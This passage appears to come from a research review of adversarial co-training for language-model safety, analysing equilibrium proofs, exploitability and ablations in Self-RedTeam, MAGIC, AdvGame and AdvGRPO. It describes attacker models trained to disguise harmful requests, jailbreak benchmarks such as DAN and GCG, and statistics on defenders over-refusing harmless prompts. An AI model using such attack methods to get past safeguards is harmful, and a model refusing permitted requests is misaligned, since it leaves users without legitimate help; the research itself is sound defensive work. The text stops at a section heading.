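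Their Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least zero. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, as a safe but unhelpful reply. It then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt, for a score of −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker has nothing to gain by switching, so the average must already be −1.
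3. A defender that refused everything would average zero against the same attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The defender can always refuse, which guarantees it a payoff of at least zero, so the value of the game to the defender cannot be negative. If some prompt pushed the defender's payoff below zero, an attacker at equilibrium would already be using it, and the value would be negative. Therefore, no such prompt exists at equilibrium.

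A small example has two possible prompts and two possible replies. The numbers are the defender's scores, and the attacker's are the negatives.

| Prompt | Refuse | Answer in full |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request for malware | 0 | −1 |
| Question about stopping a Linux process | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the defender answers both prompts in full and the attacker sends the Linux question, for a score of +1. The attacker gains by switching to the malware request, which lowers the score to −1. The defender can then raise it to 0 by refusing that request. Neither side can now gain by switching again. If the attacker went back to the Linux question, the defender would answer it and score +1.

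The game in the table has another equilibrium, in which the defender refuses both prompts and the attacker keeps sending the malware request. The attacker would get the same result from either prompt, and the defender would gain nothing by answering the other prompt, because the attacker never sends it. Theorem 1 therefore allows a defender that refuses everything.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards rule out that outcome by penalising refusals of harmless requests. But they also mean the assumption about refusal might not hold, because refusing a harmless request earns $h-r$, which is negative if the refusal reward $r$ is larger than the harmlessness reward $h$. Liu and colleagues don't give values for $h$ and $r$, but with MAGIC's values the refusal would earn 0.5, which is enough for the proof.

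### From the average reply to every reply

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. Wen and colleagues point out that, for a defender like this, the proof shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least zero.

The gap appears if the table also includes a question about medicine doses, scored +1 for a careful answer and −1 for a careless one. A defender that is careless one time in four averages +0.5 on this question. The attacker never asks it, because the malware request holds the score to 0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, even though a quarter of the defender's answers to the dose question would be unsafe.

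MAGIC's theorem uses a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which suits games where one player moves after seeing the other's move. In this equilibrium, the defender gives the best available reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker does as well as it can against that defender. Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has some fallback reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least zero, and conclude that every reply the defender has any chance of giving does too.

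The proof works prompt by prompt. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored below the top score, it could raise its average by giving a top-scoring reply instead. At equilibrium it therefore gives only top-scoring replies, which score at least as high as the fallback.

This is a stronger result, but the difference disappears for the rewards that Self-RedTeam uses. Every prompt has a reply that earns the maximum reward of $h+r$, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a harmless answer if it isn't. A defender at a Nash equilibrium must therefore average $h+r$ on every prompt, because if it averaged less on one, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Since no reply earns more than $h+r$, the defender can only average that much if it never gives a bad reply.

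The stricter concept also assumes more of the conclusion. MAGIC's safety proof does not rely on the attacker. It assumes that the defender already gives the best possible reply to every prompt, and concludes that those replies are safe.

### Why AdvGame has only one equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium, which is a different claim from safety. Their argument relies on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. Each player maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Without the penalty, two equally good replies could share the probability in any proportion, so there could be many best strategies. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak. For a given prompt $x$ and reward $R$, the peak is at

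$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The attacker's strategy does not appear in this formula, so one can solve for the defender first. The attacker then faces a problem of the same kind against a known opponent, and that problem also has a single peak.

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a positive number, so any unsafe reply the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between a safe and an unsafe reply cuts the odds of the unsafe one by a factor of about 22,000, while a gap of 0.1 cuts them by a factor of only 2.7.

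The proof also assumes that the policies are "tabular", meaning that each is a table with a separate entry for every possible reply to every possible prompt. Training can then change the entries for one prompt without affecting another. A language model produces all its replies from the same weights, so a change that fixes one reply can spoil another. An objective that is concave in the table's entries also need not be concave in the weights, so training could stop at a local maximum below the global one.

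Paulus and colleagues also note that their equilibrium defender knows the original seed request and whether it was harmful, while the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewrite and has to infer the rest. If a harmful and a harmless seed can lead to the same rewrite, no defender that sees only the rewrite can match the equilibrium defender on both.

### Do the assumptions hold?

**The theorems assume that the judge is right.** In them, a reply is "safe" if the judge's score is high enough. If the judge gave working malware a score of +1, Theorem 1 would still hold, and the equilibrium defender could supply the malware. Liu and colleagues repeated their training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and the defender did better on 8 of 11 safety metrics, so the gains probably don't depend on the quirks of one judge. A guarantee of real safety requires much more than this, because training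 favours any unsafe replies that the judge overrates.

Step 2 of the proof assumes that the attacker can produce any prompt that breaks the defender. An equilibrium against a more restricted attacker protects only against the prompts that attacker can send. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker can search all possible strings. They use the KL penalty to keep their attacker's prompts close to human-readable text, and they leave unreadable attacks such as GCG's to a separate filter that looks for improbable wording. In theory the penalised attacker can still produce any string its starting model could write, but most of those strings are too unlikely to ever appear in training. AdvGRPO's attacker explores even less, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it settled on a few framings.

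Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches it. Wen and colleagues say an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training the two sides in turn. Such procedures can cycle instead of converging. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes a method for finding approximate equilibria, reports that earlier techniques usually cycle or diverge.

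Liu and colleagues cite the defender's almost 100% harmless replies during training as evidence that Self-RedTeam gets close to equilibrium. But their defender trained on stored attacks also reached a near-perfect rate, which they attribute to overfitting. The benchmarks are more informative. Their largest Qwen model still failed on over a third of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. If the attacker could send any prompt and training had reached equilibrium, the failure rate would be zero by the training judge's standards. Either training stopped before reaching equilibrium, or it approached the equilibrium of a narrower game in which the attacker could send only some prompts.

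Self-RedTeam's extra rewards for formatting and for keeping the seed's label are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as constraints on which strategies the players may use. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The remaining payoff is zero-sum, so they conclude that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim".

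The proof does not carry over directly, because it uses an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt and a defender that always refuses, and the constraints forbid both. It can be repaired by changing only what happens on harmful seeds. The attacker sends that harmful prompt for every harmful seed and behaves as before on harmless ones, while the defender refuses harmful prompts and answers the others as before. The contradiction then follows, provided the attacker may use that prompt for any harmful seed.

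In practice, the constraints are enforced only through penalties, so a player can still violate them. Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties keep the result close to the constrained equilibrium, but they don't show that theirs are large enough. Their argument also leaves out the drift penalty and the supervised loss, and the supervised loss clearly affects the result of training, since it made the defender more vulnerable. A Nash equilibrium also concerns what each player could gain by changing *alone*, but the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam share one set of weights, so any update to the attacker also changes the defender.

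### Exploitability: how far from equilibrium?

Researchers can measure the distance from equilibrium instead of assuming it is small. Exploitability is the total amount the players could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed fixed. Let $V(A,D)$ be the defender's average score when attacker $A$ plays defender $D$. In a zero-sum game the two gains add up to

$$\text{Expl}(A,D)=\max_{D'}V(A,D')-\min_{A'}V(A',D).$$

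Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium, and it also yields a version of Theorem 1 for imperfect training. The first term is at least zero, because the defender could refuse everything. The second term is at most the defender's average score on its worst prompt, because the attacker could always send that prompt. The defender's average score on every prompt is therefore at least $-\text{Expl}$. If exploitability is 0.05, and no reply to a given harmful prompt can score above zero, the defender replies unsafely to that prompt at most 5% of the time.

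For safety, the most important quantity is how much a new attacker could gain. This can be estimated by freezing the finished defender, training a fresh attacker against it, and comparing the result with the original attacker's. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Approximate Exploitability* for games too large to solve exactly, using search and reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. In small games their estimates converged to the true exploitability, and in large ones their method learned to exploit an AlphaZero-type agent, a strong game-playing system trained by self-play. The estimate is one-sided, because a better attacker might succeed where the fresh one failed.

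None of the four co-training groups appears to have estimated exploitability. Wen and colleagues came closest with a tournament between saved attackers and defenders, but it included only attackers that had already appeared in training. Paulus and colleagues tested their finished Qwen defender with outside attacks, and GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the attacker trained alongside the defender. The two attackers had very different budgets, and AdvGame's penalty on unreadable text would apply to GCG's prompts within its own game. Still, the co-trained attacker was evidently not the strongest this defender could face.

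An earlier project by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, did track exploitability. They trained attackers and defenders with three billion parameters for multi-turn conversations, and kept a growing population of each rather than only the latest pair. In every round they computed the equilibrium mix of the existing models, trained a new attacker and a new defender against that mix, and added both to the populations. They plot exploitability over the rounds and report convergence towards an approximate equilibrium. Their measure covers only mixtures of models in the population, so it would not reflect an attack that none of those models had learned.

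The missing test, training a new attacker against a frozen defender, should take about as much computation as a Self-RedTeam run, which lasts only a few hours. Repeating it from several starting points would give a more trustworthy estimate.

### The theorems as motivation

Liu and colleagues present Theorem 1 as a motivation for self-play and acknowledge that an exact equilibrium and zero harmful replies are hard to achieve in practice. They argue that the theorem still identifies a safe endpoint to train towards. They add that holding either player fixed stops the two from adapting to each other and removes the guarantee. Wen and colleagues likewise use their equilibrium to guide the design of the training procedure.

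That is a reasonable use of an idealised result, and the point about fixed players is partly right, because training on a fixed list does not reward a defender for replying well to prompts outside it. But the theory gives limited support to co-training in particular. In the MAGIC and AdvGame proofs, the best defender is the same whatever the attacker does. With tabular policies, training on a fixed list of every possible prompt would produce that defender too.

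No real list contains every prompt and training time is limited, so a learning attacker is useful for choosing which prompts the defender practises on. The theorems don't show that it chooses better prompts than a frozen attacker or a well-made stored collection would provide, so that has to be tested in experiments.

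## Controlled experiments: changing only the attacker

An experiment could isolate the effect of a learning attacker by training two defenders from the same starting model, with the same requests, judge, learning method and computing time, and letting the attacker learn in only one run. The published ablations come close to this design, but most also change something else, which could often explain the result.

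### The 95% headline

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam improves the safety of already safety-trained models by up to 95%. They compare against the model before Self-RedTeam training, so the figure includes the effect of all the added training. The 95% matches the relative drop in attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3.1 8B on plainly worded harmful requests in WildGuardTest, a set of test prompts, from 6.3% to 0.3%.

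The appendix gives results on the same benchmark for a Llama defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed list of requests, without a learning attacker. Its ASR was also 0.3%, so on the benchmark that best fits the headline, training on fixed requests did as well as training against a learning attacker.

### Fixed requests against a learning attacker

That fixed-list defender is the right control for Self-RedTeam because it has the same starting model, judge and training settings. Liu and colleagues trained it from five starting models, with and without the supervised loss that preserves conversational ability. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the fixed-list defender's before each arrow and the co-trained defender's after it. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules.

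| Model | WildJailbreak, with supervised loss | WildJailbreak, without | DAN, with supervised loss | DAN, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5 → 53.9 | 68.1 → 51.0 | 32.8 → 33.0 | 18.6 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 → 48.9 | 59.4 → 31.8 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 12.4 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5 → 37.2 | 51.4 → 27.2 | 10.4 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 → 21.4 | 34.5 → 14.0 | 23.0 → 23.9 | 19.7 → 24.6 |
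| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2 → 24.0 | 69.5 → 53.6 | 45.2 → 39.6 | 54.2 → 53.7 |

Co-training lowered the WildJailbreak rate in all ten comparisons, by an average of 21 points without the supervised loss and 11 points with it. Both kinds of defender became much worse at conversation when trained without the loss, but for the three Qwen models, including it removed co-training's whole advantage on DAN. On HarmBench's stored jailbreaks, co-training with the loss helped the 14B model by only two points and made almost no difference to the 7B model or the ordinary Llama.

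The gains may be largest on WildJailbreak because that benchmark most resembles the training. Self-RedTeam's seed requests come from the same dataset, and its attacker is trained to disguise them. The dataset's creators made the test prompts in the same way. DAN's jailbreaks look quite different from these prompts.

Some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that the WildJailbreak rate for the Llama with its refusals removed averaged 24.0% over eight checkpoints, with a spread of ±8.1 points. If the other models vary as much between runs, the 4.5-point gap for the ordinary Llama is weak evidence by itself, although it is in the same direction as the other gaps.

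A bigger problem is that, going by the description of the data, the control defender trained only on undisguised requests from a fixed list, while in the co-trained runs the attacker rewrote half of the requests. The control's weakness on WildJailbreak might show that a defender needs *some* disguised requests in training, which a stored collection like the one in WildJailbreak's own training data could supply. The control had no attacker, although Liu and colleagues describe it as training against a "static attacker".

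### How the average gain adds up

Liu and colleagues report a further 17.33% improvement over the fixed-list defender for the 14B model, with both defenders trained using the supervised loss. They do not explain the calculation, but averaging the relative changes on the 11 safety and compliance measures in their table gives 17.3%, and the same method reproduces their figure for the gain over the untouched model.

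More than half of that average comes from one benchmark, the plainly worded requests in WildGuardTest, where the ASR fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without it, the average is 9%. In absolute terms, the ASR fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the six benchmarks with an ASR, mostly because of a 13.3-point fall on WildJailbreak.

The co-trained runs also used more resources. Without the supervised loss, they took 44 to 48% longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to 50% more training samples. The extra samples may all have come from the attacker. It rewrites half the requests, and each rewrite is a training sample for the shared model, which would account for exactly 50% more. The defender would then have trained on the same number of requests in both runs.

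The difference in time was smaller with the supervised loss, where co-training took 15% longer than the control on Qwen 7B and slightly less time on Llama. Computing time therefore probably doesn't explain much of the WildJailbreak gap. The fixed-list defender was already winning nearly all its training games, so more passes through the same list would have improved it little.

### In MAGIC, the static defenders refuse more

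MAGIC has a closer control, the defender trained against a frozen attacker. Wen and colleagues also tested a "No-Game" defender, trained only on plain requests, and MAGIC-base, in which the attacker learns during the game but is not first trained on example rewrites.

The table shows percentages from the full ablation in the paper's appendix. "Disguised harmless" is the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. XSTest contains short, harmless questions with alarming words.

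| Defender | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | Disguised harmless | XSTest | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Disguised harmless | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 65.9 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| No-Game | 2.4 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 7.3 | 51.2 | 96.4 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 2.8 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| MAGIC-base | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 4.1 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 28.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 |

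Full MAGIC has the highest ASR of the four trained defenders on both models, including on WildJailbreak. On Qwen, the frozen-attacker defender did better than full MAGIC on eight of the nine measures of harmful behaviour.

Wen and colleagues report two different WildJailbreak ASRs for the No-Game defender on Qwen, 12.7% in the main text and 2.4% in the appendix. The neighbouring row in the main text, for the frozen attacker, also has 12.7%, which suggests a copying error, though they don't mention the discrepancy. With either figure, the No-Game defender stopped more attacks than full MAGIC did.

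Wen and colleagues base their case for co-training on how well a defender both stops attacks and answers harmless requests. The No-Game defender answered 99.6% of XSTest's short questions but only about half of the disguised harmless prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse anything worded like an attack. It had never trained on harmless requests with suspicious wording. The frozen attacker supplied some, and compliance on Qwen rose to 91.6%. Letting the attacker learn raised it to 96.8%, which makes sense because MAGIC's attacker also earns a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request.

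Qwen's conversational performance also improved, as its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.5% with the frozen attacker to 33.2% with full MAGIC, close to the original model's 33.7%.

### Is the trade worth it?

On Qwen, full MAGIC, which lets the attacker learn, had an attack success rate 7.1 points higher than training with a frozen attacker, and its compliance with harmless requests was 5.2 points higher. Given 100 disguised attacks and 100 suspicious-looking harmless requests, the co-trained defender would give about seven more harmful answers and five fewer needless refusals, which few developers would want. Which method is better for a given model depends on the ratio of harmless requests to attacks it receives, and on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal.

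With 100 attacks and 10,000 such harmless requests, it would still give seven more harmful answers but avoid 520 needless refusals, or about 73 for each extra harmful answer. For Llama, the figure is 109. A developer might accept that trade-off for mild harms but not for help with a weapon.

Researchers could avoid this judgement by comparing defenders at the same level of compliance. MAGIC's reward for correct refusals and answers has half the weight of its reward for harmlessness. Raising that weight in the frozen-attacker run would probably make the defender answer more harmless requests, and some setting might match full MAGIC's 96.8%. If the frozen-attacker defender still had the lower ASR, co-training would have no advantage on these two measures. If its ASR rose above 19.8%, the case for co-training would be much stronger. The ablation has only one result for each variant, so it can't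 distinguish a better defender from one that is merely less cautious.

The same issue affects Self-RedTeam in the other direction. With the supervised loss, its co-trained defenders answered fewer disguised harmless prompts than the fixed-list defenders on all five models. Compliance fell only slightly for the 14B Qwen, from 98.8% to 96.9%, while the ASR fell by 13.3 points. For the Llama with refusals removed, compliance fell from 89.4% to 80.6%.

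Co-training does not reliably prevent over-refusal either. The Llama that Liu and colleagues co-trained without hidden reasoning had a WildJailbreak ASR of only 2.4%, but it refused nearly half of the disguised harmless prompts, much like MAGIC's No-Game defender.

### Two similar baselines with opposite results

So co-training lowered the WildJailbreak ASR in Self-RedTeam and raised it in MAGIC. Much of this disagreement comes from the baselines. Both groups trained their baseline defenders from Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on plain requests from WildJailbreak, with rewards for harmless replies and for refusing only when appropriate. Self-RedTeam's fixed-list defender, trained without the supervised loss, had an ASR of 59.4% and answered 98.5% of disguised harmless prompts. MAGIC's No-Game defender had an ASR of 2.4% and answered 49.6% of disguised harmless prompts.

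One became slightly more cautious than the original model and the other became extremely cautious. The 57-point gap is about twice the largest difference in WildJailbreak ASR between static and co-trained defenders in the two tables above. The groups used different judges to score the replies, but that can't explain most of the gap, since the judges' scores for the original model differ by only 16 points.

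The training settings are a more likely cause. The two groups used different update rules and gave the defender different instructions about reasoning. Neither group varied these settings for its static baseline to see how much they matter.

It is therefore risky to treat static training as having a single effect. Co-training can improve safety a lot over a static defender that remains close to the original model, but can improve only compliance over one that has learned to refuse nearly everything suspicious. In both papers, the co-trained Qwen 7B fell between these extremes, with an ASR of 31.8% in Self-RedTeam (without the supervised loss) and 19.8% in MAGIC.

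### Is a learning attacker better, or just stronger?

Paulus and colleagues also include a fixed attacker among their AdvGame ablations. It had learned the required output format but had never trained to succeed, while the co-trained attacker trained to succeed throughout. Any advantage for the co-trained defender could therefore come from facing a stronger attacker, even if the attacker's adaptation to that particular defender made no difference.

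Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training made their attacker much stronger against GPT-4.1. With a single message, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 29% of HarmBench's goals when given only instructions and 69.5% after training. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on only 14%, so willingness to write attacks is not enough to make a strong attacker. AdvGame's attackers had different instructions and a different target, but its fixed attacker was probably also a weak opponent because it had not been trained to succeed.

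To separate the effect of the attacker's strength from the effect of its adaptation, an experiment could freeze the final attacker from a co-training run and train a new defender against it. This would still control for strength imperfectly, because an attack that works well on one defender may not work on another.

MAGIC comes closer to separating the two. Its frozen attacker has the same preparation as the learning attacker in the full method, so that comparison tests the attacker's learning during the game. Comparing full MAGIC with MAGIC-base shows what the preparation contributes when both attackers learn. On Qwen, letting the prepared attacker learn raised the ASR by 7.1 points and compliance with disguised harmless prompts by 5.2. Preparing the learning attacker raised them by 11.8 and 9.2. The attacker's starting ability therefore mattered at least as much as its ability to learn.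 (The Llama comparison is less clean, because MAGIC-base used a Llama attacker with its refusals removed.)

By contrast, letting the attacker learn lowered the ASR in Wang and colleagues' experiment with software tools, so the effect evidently depends on the task, the rewards, or both.

### Stronger attackers in AdvGRPO

AdvGRPO provides evidence about attacker strength, although its ablations include no frozen attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same 7B Qwen defender against either a 7B or a 14B attacker. The defender's WildJailbreak ASR was 31.7% after training against the 7B attacker and 21.2% after training against the 14B attacker. The larger attacker also led to lower ASR on the other three attack benchmarks, though only by 1.7 points on DAN.

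They conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. But compliance with disguised harmless prompts fell from 95.6% to 88.8%, so the larger attacker may also have made the defender more cautious.

They then removed the attacker's pre-game training and repeated both versions with three random seeds. The figures below are means and standard deviations, in percent.

| Benchmark | With earlier attacker training | Without it |
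|---|---|---|
| HarmBench ASR | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak ASR | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| DAN ASR | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest ASR | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| XSTest answered | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

All four attack rates were higher without the earlier training, but three seeds are too few to say by how much. For WildJailbreak, the standard error of the difference is

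$$\sqrt{\frac{5.4^2}{3}+\frac{16.9^2}{3}}\approx 10.2$$

points, about as large as the 10.3-point difference itself. HarmBench has the clearest result, at about two standard errors, and even that falls short of the usual threshold for such a small sample. The agreement between benchmarks is some reassurance, though less than it seems, because all four tested the same few defenders.

A stronger attacker lowered the ASR in AdvGRPO, whereas preparing the attacker raised it in MAGIC. One likely reason is that MAGIC's attacker also rewrites harmless requests. Preparing it makes both kinds of rewrite more convincing, so the defender has to learn to refuse fewer harmless requests as well as recognise harmful ones better. AdvGRPO's attacker never disguises harmless requests, so a stronger one makes the defender more likely to refuse, and little in the training counteracts this. This explanation fits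 the fall in compliance seen with the 14B attacker, but neither group has tested it directly.

### Reinforcement learning or supervised training?

The experiments above compare only defenders trained with reinforcement learning. A developer with a stored collection of attacks also has to decide whether to use reinforcement learning at all, since supervised fine-tuning is simpler.

The two methods are closer than they look. Suppose each good reply earns a reward of 1 and each bad one earns 0, and the model gives a good reply with probability $p$. The basic policy gradient is then

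$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\middle|\,y\text{ is good}\right].$$

Apart from the factor $p$, the right-hand side is the update from supervised training on the model's *own* good replies. In this simple form, reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised training because the answers come from the current model instead of a stored list. Practical methods also subtract the average reward, so that bad replies become less likely. A fair test of reinforcement learning should therefore include a model trained with supervision on its own good replies to the same attacks. Otherwise an improvement might come from better answers.

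*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares the two approaches in its work on TARS, a training recipe that combines reinforcement learning with reasoning before answering. "Adaptive" means that the model can adjust its reasoning to each prompt, not that the attacker changes. TARS balanced safety and needless refusal better than either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without reasoning.

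The result supports the combination but does not show how much reinforcement learning contributes by itself. If reasoning accounts for most of the gain, a supervised model that also reasons well might perform nearly as well. The benefit of reasoning also varies. It raised compliance in Self-RedTeam's Llama and lowered it in MAGIC's Qwen.

### Comparison with other defences

Liu and colleagues also compare Self-RedTeam with two defences that work on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. LLM-LAT uses latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to the activations that cause harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite them. Circuit breakers train the model to divert activations leading to harmful output before it can finish the answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are in percent.

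| Defence | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 54.0 | 25.9 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| LLM-LAT | 13.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 31.2 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 93.6 | 25.7 |

LLM-LAT stopped the most attacks but refused almost every question in XSTest. Yet it answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, nearly as many as Self-RedTeam did without the supervised loss. On Llama, it seems to refuse short questions that contain alarming words rather than harmless requests in general.

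Circuit breakers are a stronger baseline on this model. They did worse than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but better on DAN and HarmBench, with similar compliance and a higher AlpacaEval score. Liu and colleagues describe the impact of circuit breakers as limited, which fits the results on Qwen2.5 7B much better, where the WildJailbreak rate was 86.5% with circuit breakers and 86.4% without any defence.

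A defence that has no effect on a new model may have been badly configured for it. Liu and colleagues note that both rival methods are sensitive to details such as which layers to train, while Self-RedTeam needed no change of settings between Llama and Qwen. That is a practical advantage for Self-RedTeam, but it also means the Qwen comparison may not show how well circuit breakers work after tuning.

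The three methods differ in their training data, in which weights they change, and in what they reward, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. LLM-LAT searches for new attacks on the activations as the model trains, so it isn't a static baseline.

### The missing control: replaying the attacks

Another experiment would help show what a learning attacker contributes. Researchers would run co-training once, save every attack, and then train a new copy of the original defender on the saved attacks in the same order. The new defender would see the same attacks as the first one, but the attacks would not adapt to its weaknesses. The ablations in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGRPO do not include this control.

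If the new defender did as well as the original, the benefit of co-training would come from the collection of attacks it produces, which developers could make once and reuse. If the new defender did worse, the attacks would have to adapt to the model being trained to give the full benefit. Another run with the recording shuffled would test whether the order matters, for example because attacks that start easy and become harder are easier to learn from.

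This test works best when the attacker and defender are separate models. In Self-RedTeam, a single shared model also trains on writing attacks, and learning to disguise requests might help it recognise disguised ones. Replaying recorded attacks would remove both this practice and the attacker's adaptation, so either loss could explain a worse result. In MAGIC or AdvGRPO, recorded attacks could replace the attacker without changing how the defender learns.

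The runs would also need a fair budget, which could be set by matching defender updates or generated texts, for example. In MAGIC, each seed request needs five texts in the defender's phase (one attack and four replies) and eight in the attacker's phase (four attacks and four replies). If both phases use the same number of requests, co-training generates 13 texts for every five in a frozen-attacker run with the same number of defender updates. A replay needs only the four replies per request.

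Researchers can match runs by the number of defender updates, to learn which attacks improve the defender more, or by total computation, to learn which method a developer should choose. With total computation matched, the static runs could include two or three times as many updates, or a larger collection of attacks. AdvGame limited every run to 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. This leaves the runs partly unmatched, because a run with a fixed attacker has one fewer model to update at each step.

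Repeated runs matter just as much. If the WildJailbreak ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, as it did for the full AdvGRPO method, researchers would need about eight runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference at the 5% significance level. The number rises to about 70 with the 16.9-point standard deviation that Bullwinkel and colleagues found without earlier attacker training. Eight runs of each kind are feasible for models of this size, since a Self-RedTeam run takes only a few hours.

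## Comparisons between papers: judges, test sets and copied results

Ablations compare versions of a single method, so choosing between Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO requires comparing results across papers. The four papers report different results even for the model they all started from. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), in percent, on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for the same model after Self-RedTeam training.

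| Results from | Judge | Untouched | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 86.4 | 48.9 | 43 |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.6 | 41.1 | 41 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 70.1 | 44.2 | 37 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9 | 41.1 (copied) | 52 |

The last row mixes results from two set-ups. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the original model themselves but copied the Self-RedTeam figure from AdvGame's paper. Comparing the two numbers makes the improvement look bigger than any group that tested Self-RedTeam found.

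### Why the same model scores 70% or 86%

The differences in the "Untouched" column most likely come from what each group counted as a successful attack. They can't come from training, because no group had trained the model yet. All four groups used a suite of safety tests from Ai2, a research institute, but Paulus and colleagues changed the judge to GPT-4o and asked it whether a reply was harmful instead of whether it was a refusal.

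The second change implies that the original suite scores at least some benchmarks by refusal, so a reply that neither refuses nor helps with the harmful request counts as a success for the attacker. If WildJailbreak is one of those benchmarks, only the two high figures would include such harmless answers, which would make up about 17% of the untouched model's replies. This is an inference, and Liu and colleagues' stated definition of ASR, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response, would exclude harmless answers.

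AdvGame's results depend heavily on the scoring rule because its defender learns to deflect harmful requests instead of refusing them. A judge that checks for refusals could count a good deflection as a successful attack. Under that rule, AdvGame's ASR of 8.5% on WildJailbreak would probably be higher, even with the same replies.

On the disguised requests in WildGuardTest, the untouched model scored 30.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues and 38.6% in tests by Paulus and colleagues. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues reported the higher score. WildGuard therefore isn't simply a stricter judge than GPT-4o, and no single correction would convert one paper's scores into another's.

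### Do Self-RedTeam's gains hold up under other judges?

There are more possible causes for the trained model. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both tested Qwen models that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, while some of the developers' own figures are averages over three runs. The prompt format could also matter, because Self-RedTeam's defender learned to reason privately before answering and may behave differently without the instruction to do so.

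Even so, most of the gains remain. The table shows the ASR in percent before and after Self-RedTeam training, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 (43) | 69.6 → 41.1 (41) | 70.1 → 44.2 (37) |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 30.3 → 17.9 (41) | 38.6 → 22.0 (43) | 36.5 → 25.5 (30) |
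| HarmBench, stored jailbreaks | 27.8 → 16.1 (42) | 31.6 → 16.8 (47) | 36.3 → 23.7 (35) |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 (43) | 36.3 → 36.3 (0) | 32.7 → 32.3 (1) |

Two rival groups using different judges found that Self-RedTeam produced reductions of 30 to 47% on the first three benchmarks. This is better evidence than any single paper's own results, because the groups had no reason to overstate Self-RedTeam's performance.

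The exception is DAN, where the original paper's 43% reduction disappeared in both retests, although all three groups had roughly similar figures for the untouched model. A difference in the prompt format or in the released model seems a more likely explanation than Self-RedTeam having learned replies that fool WildGuard in particular, because a defender that Liu and colleagues trained against Qwen3Guard instead did just as well on DAN in their tests, at 21.1%.

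### How judge errors change a reported gain

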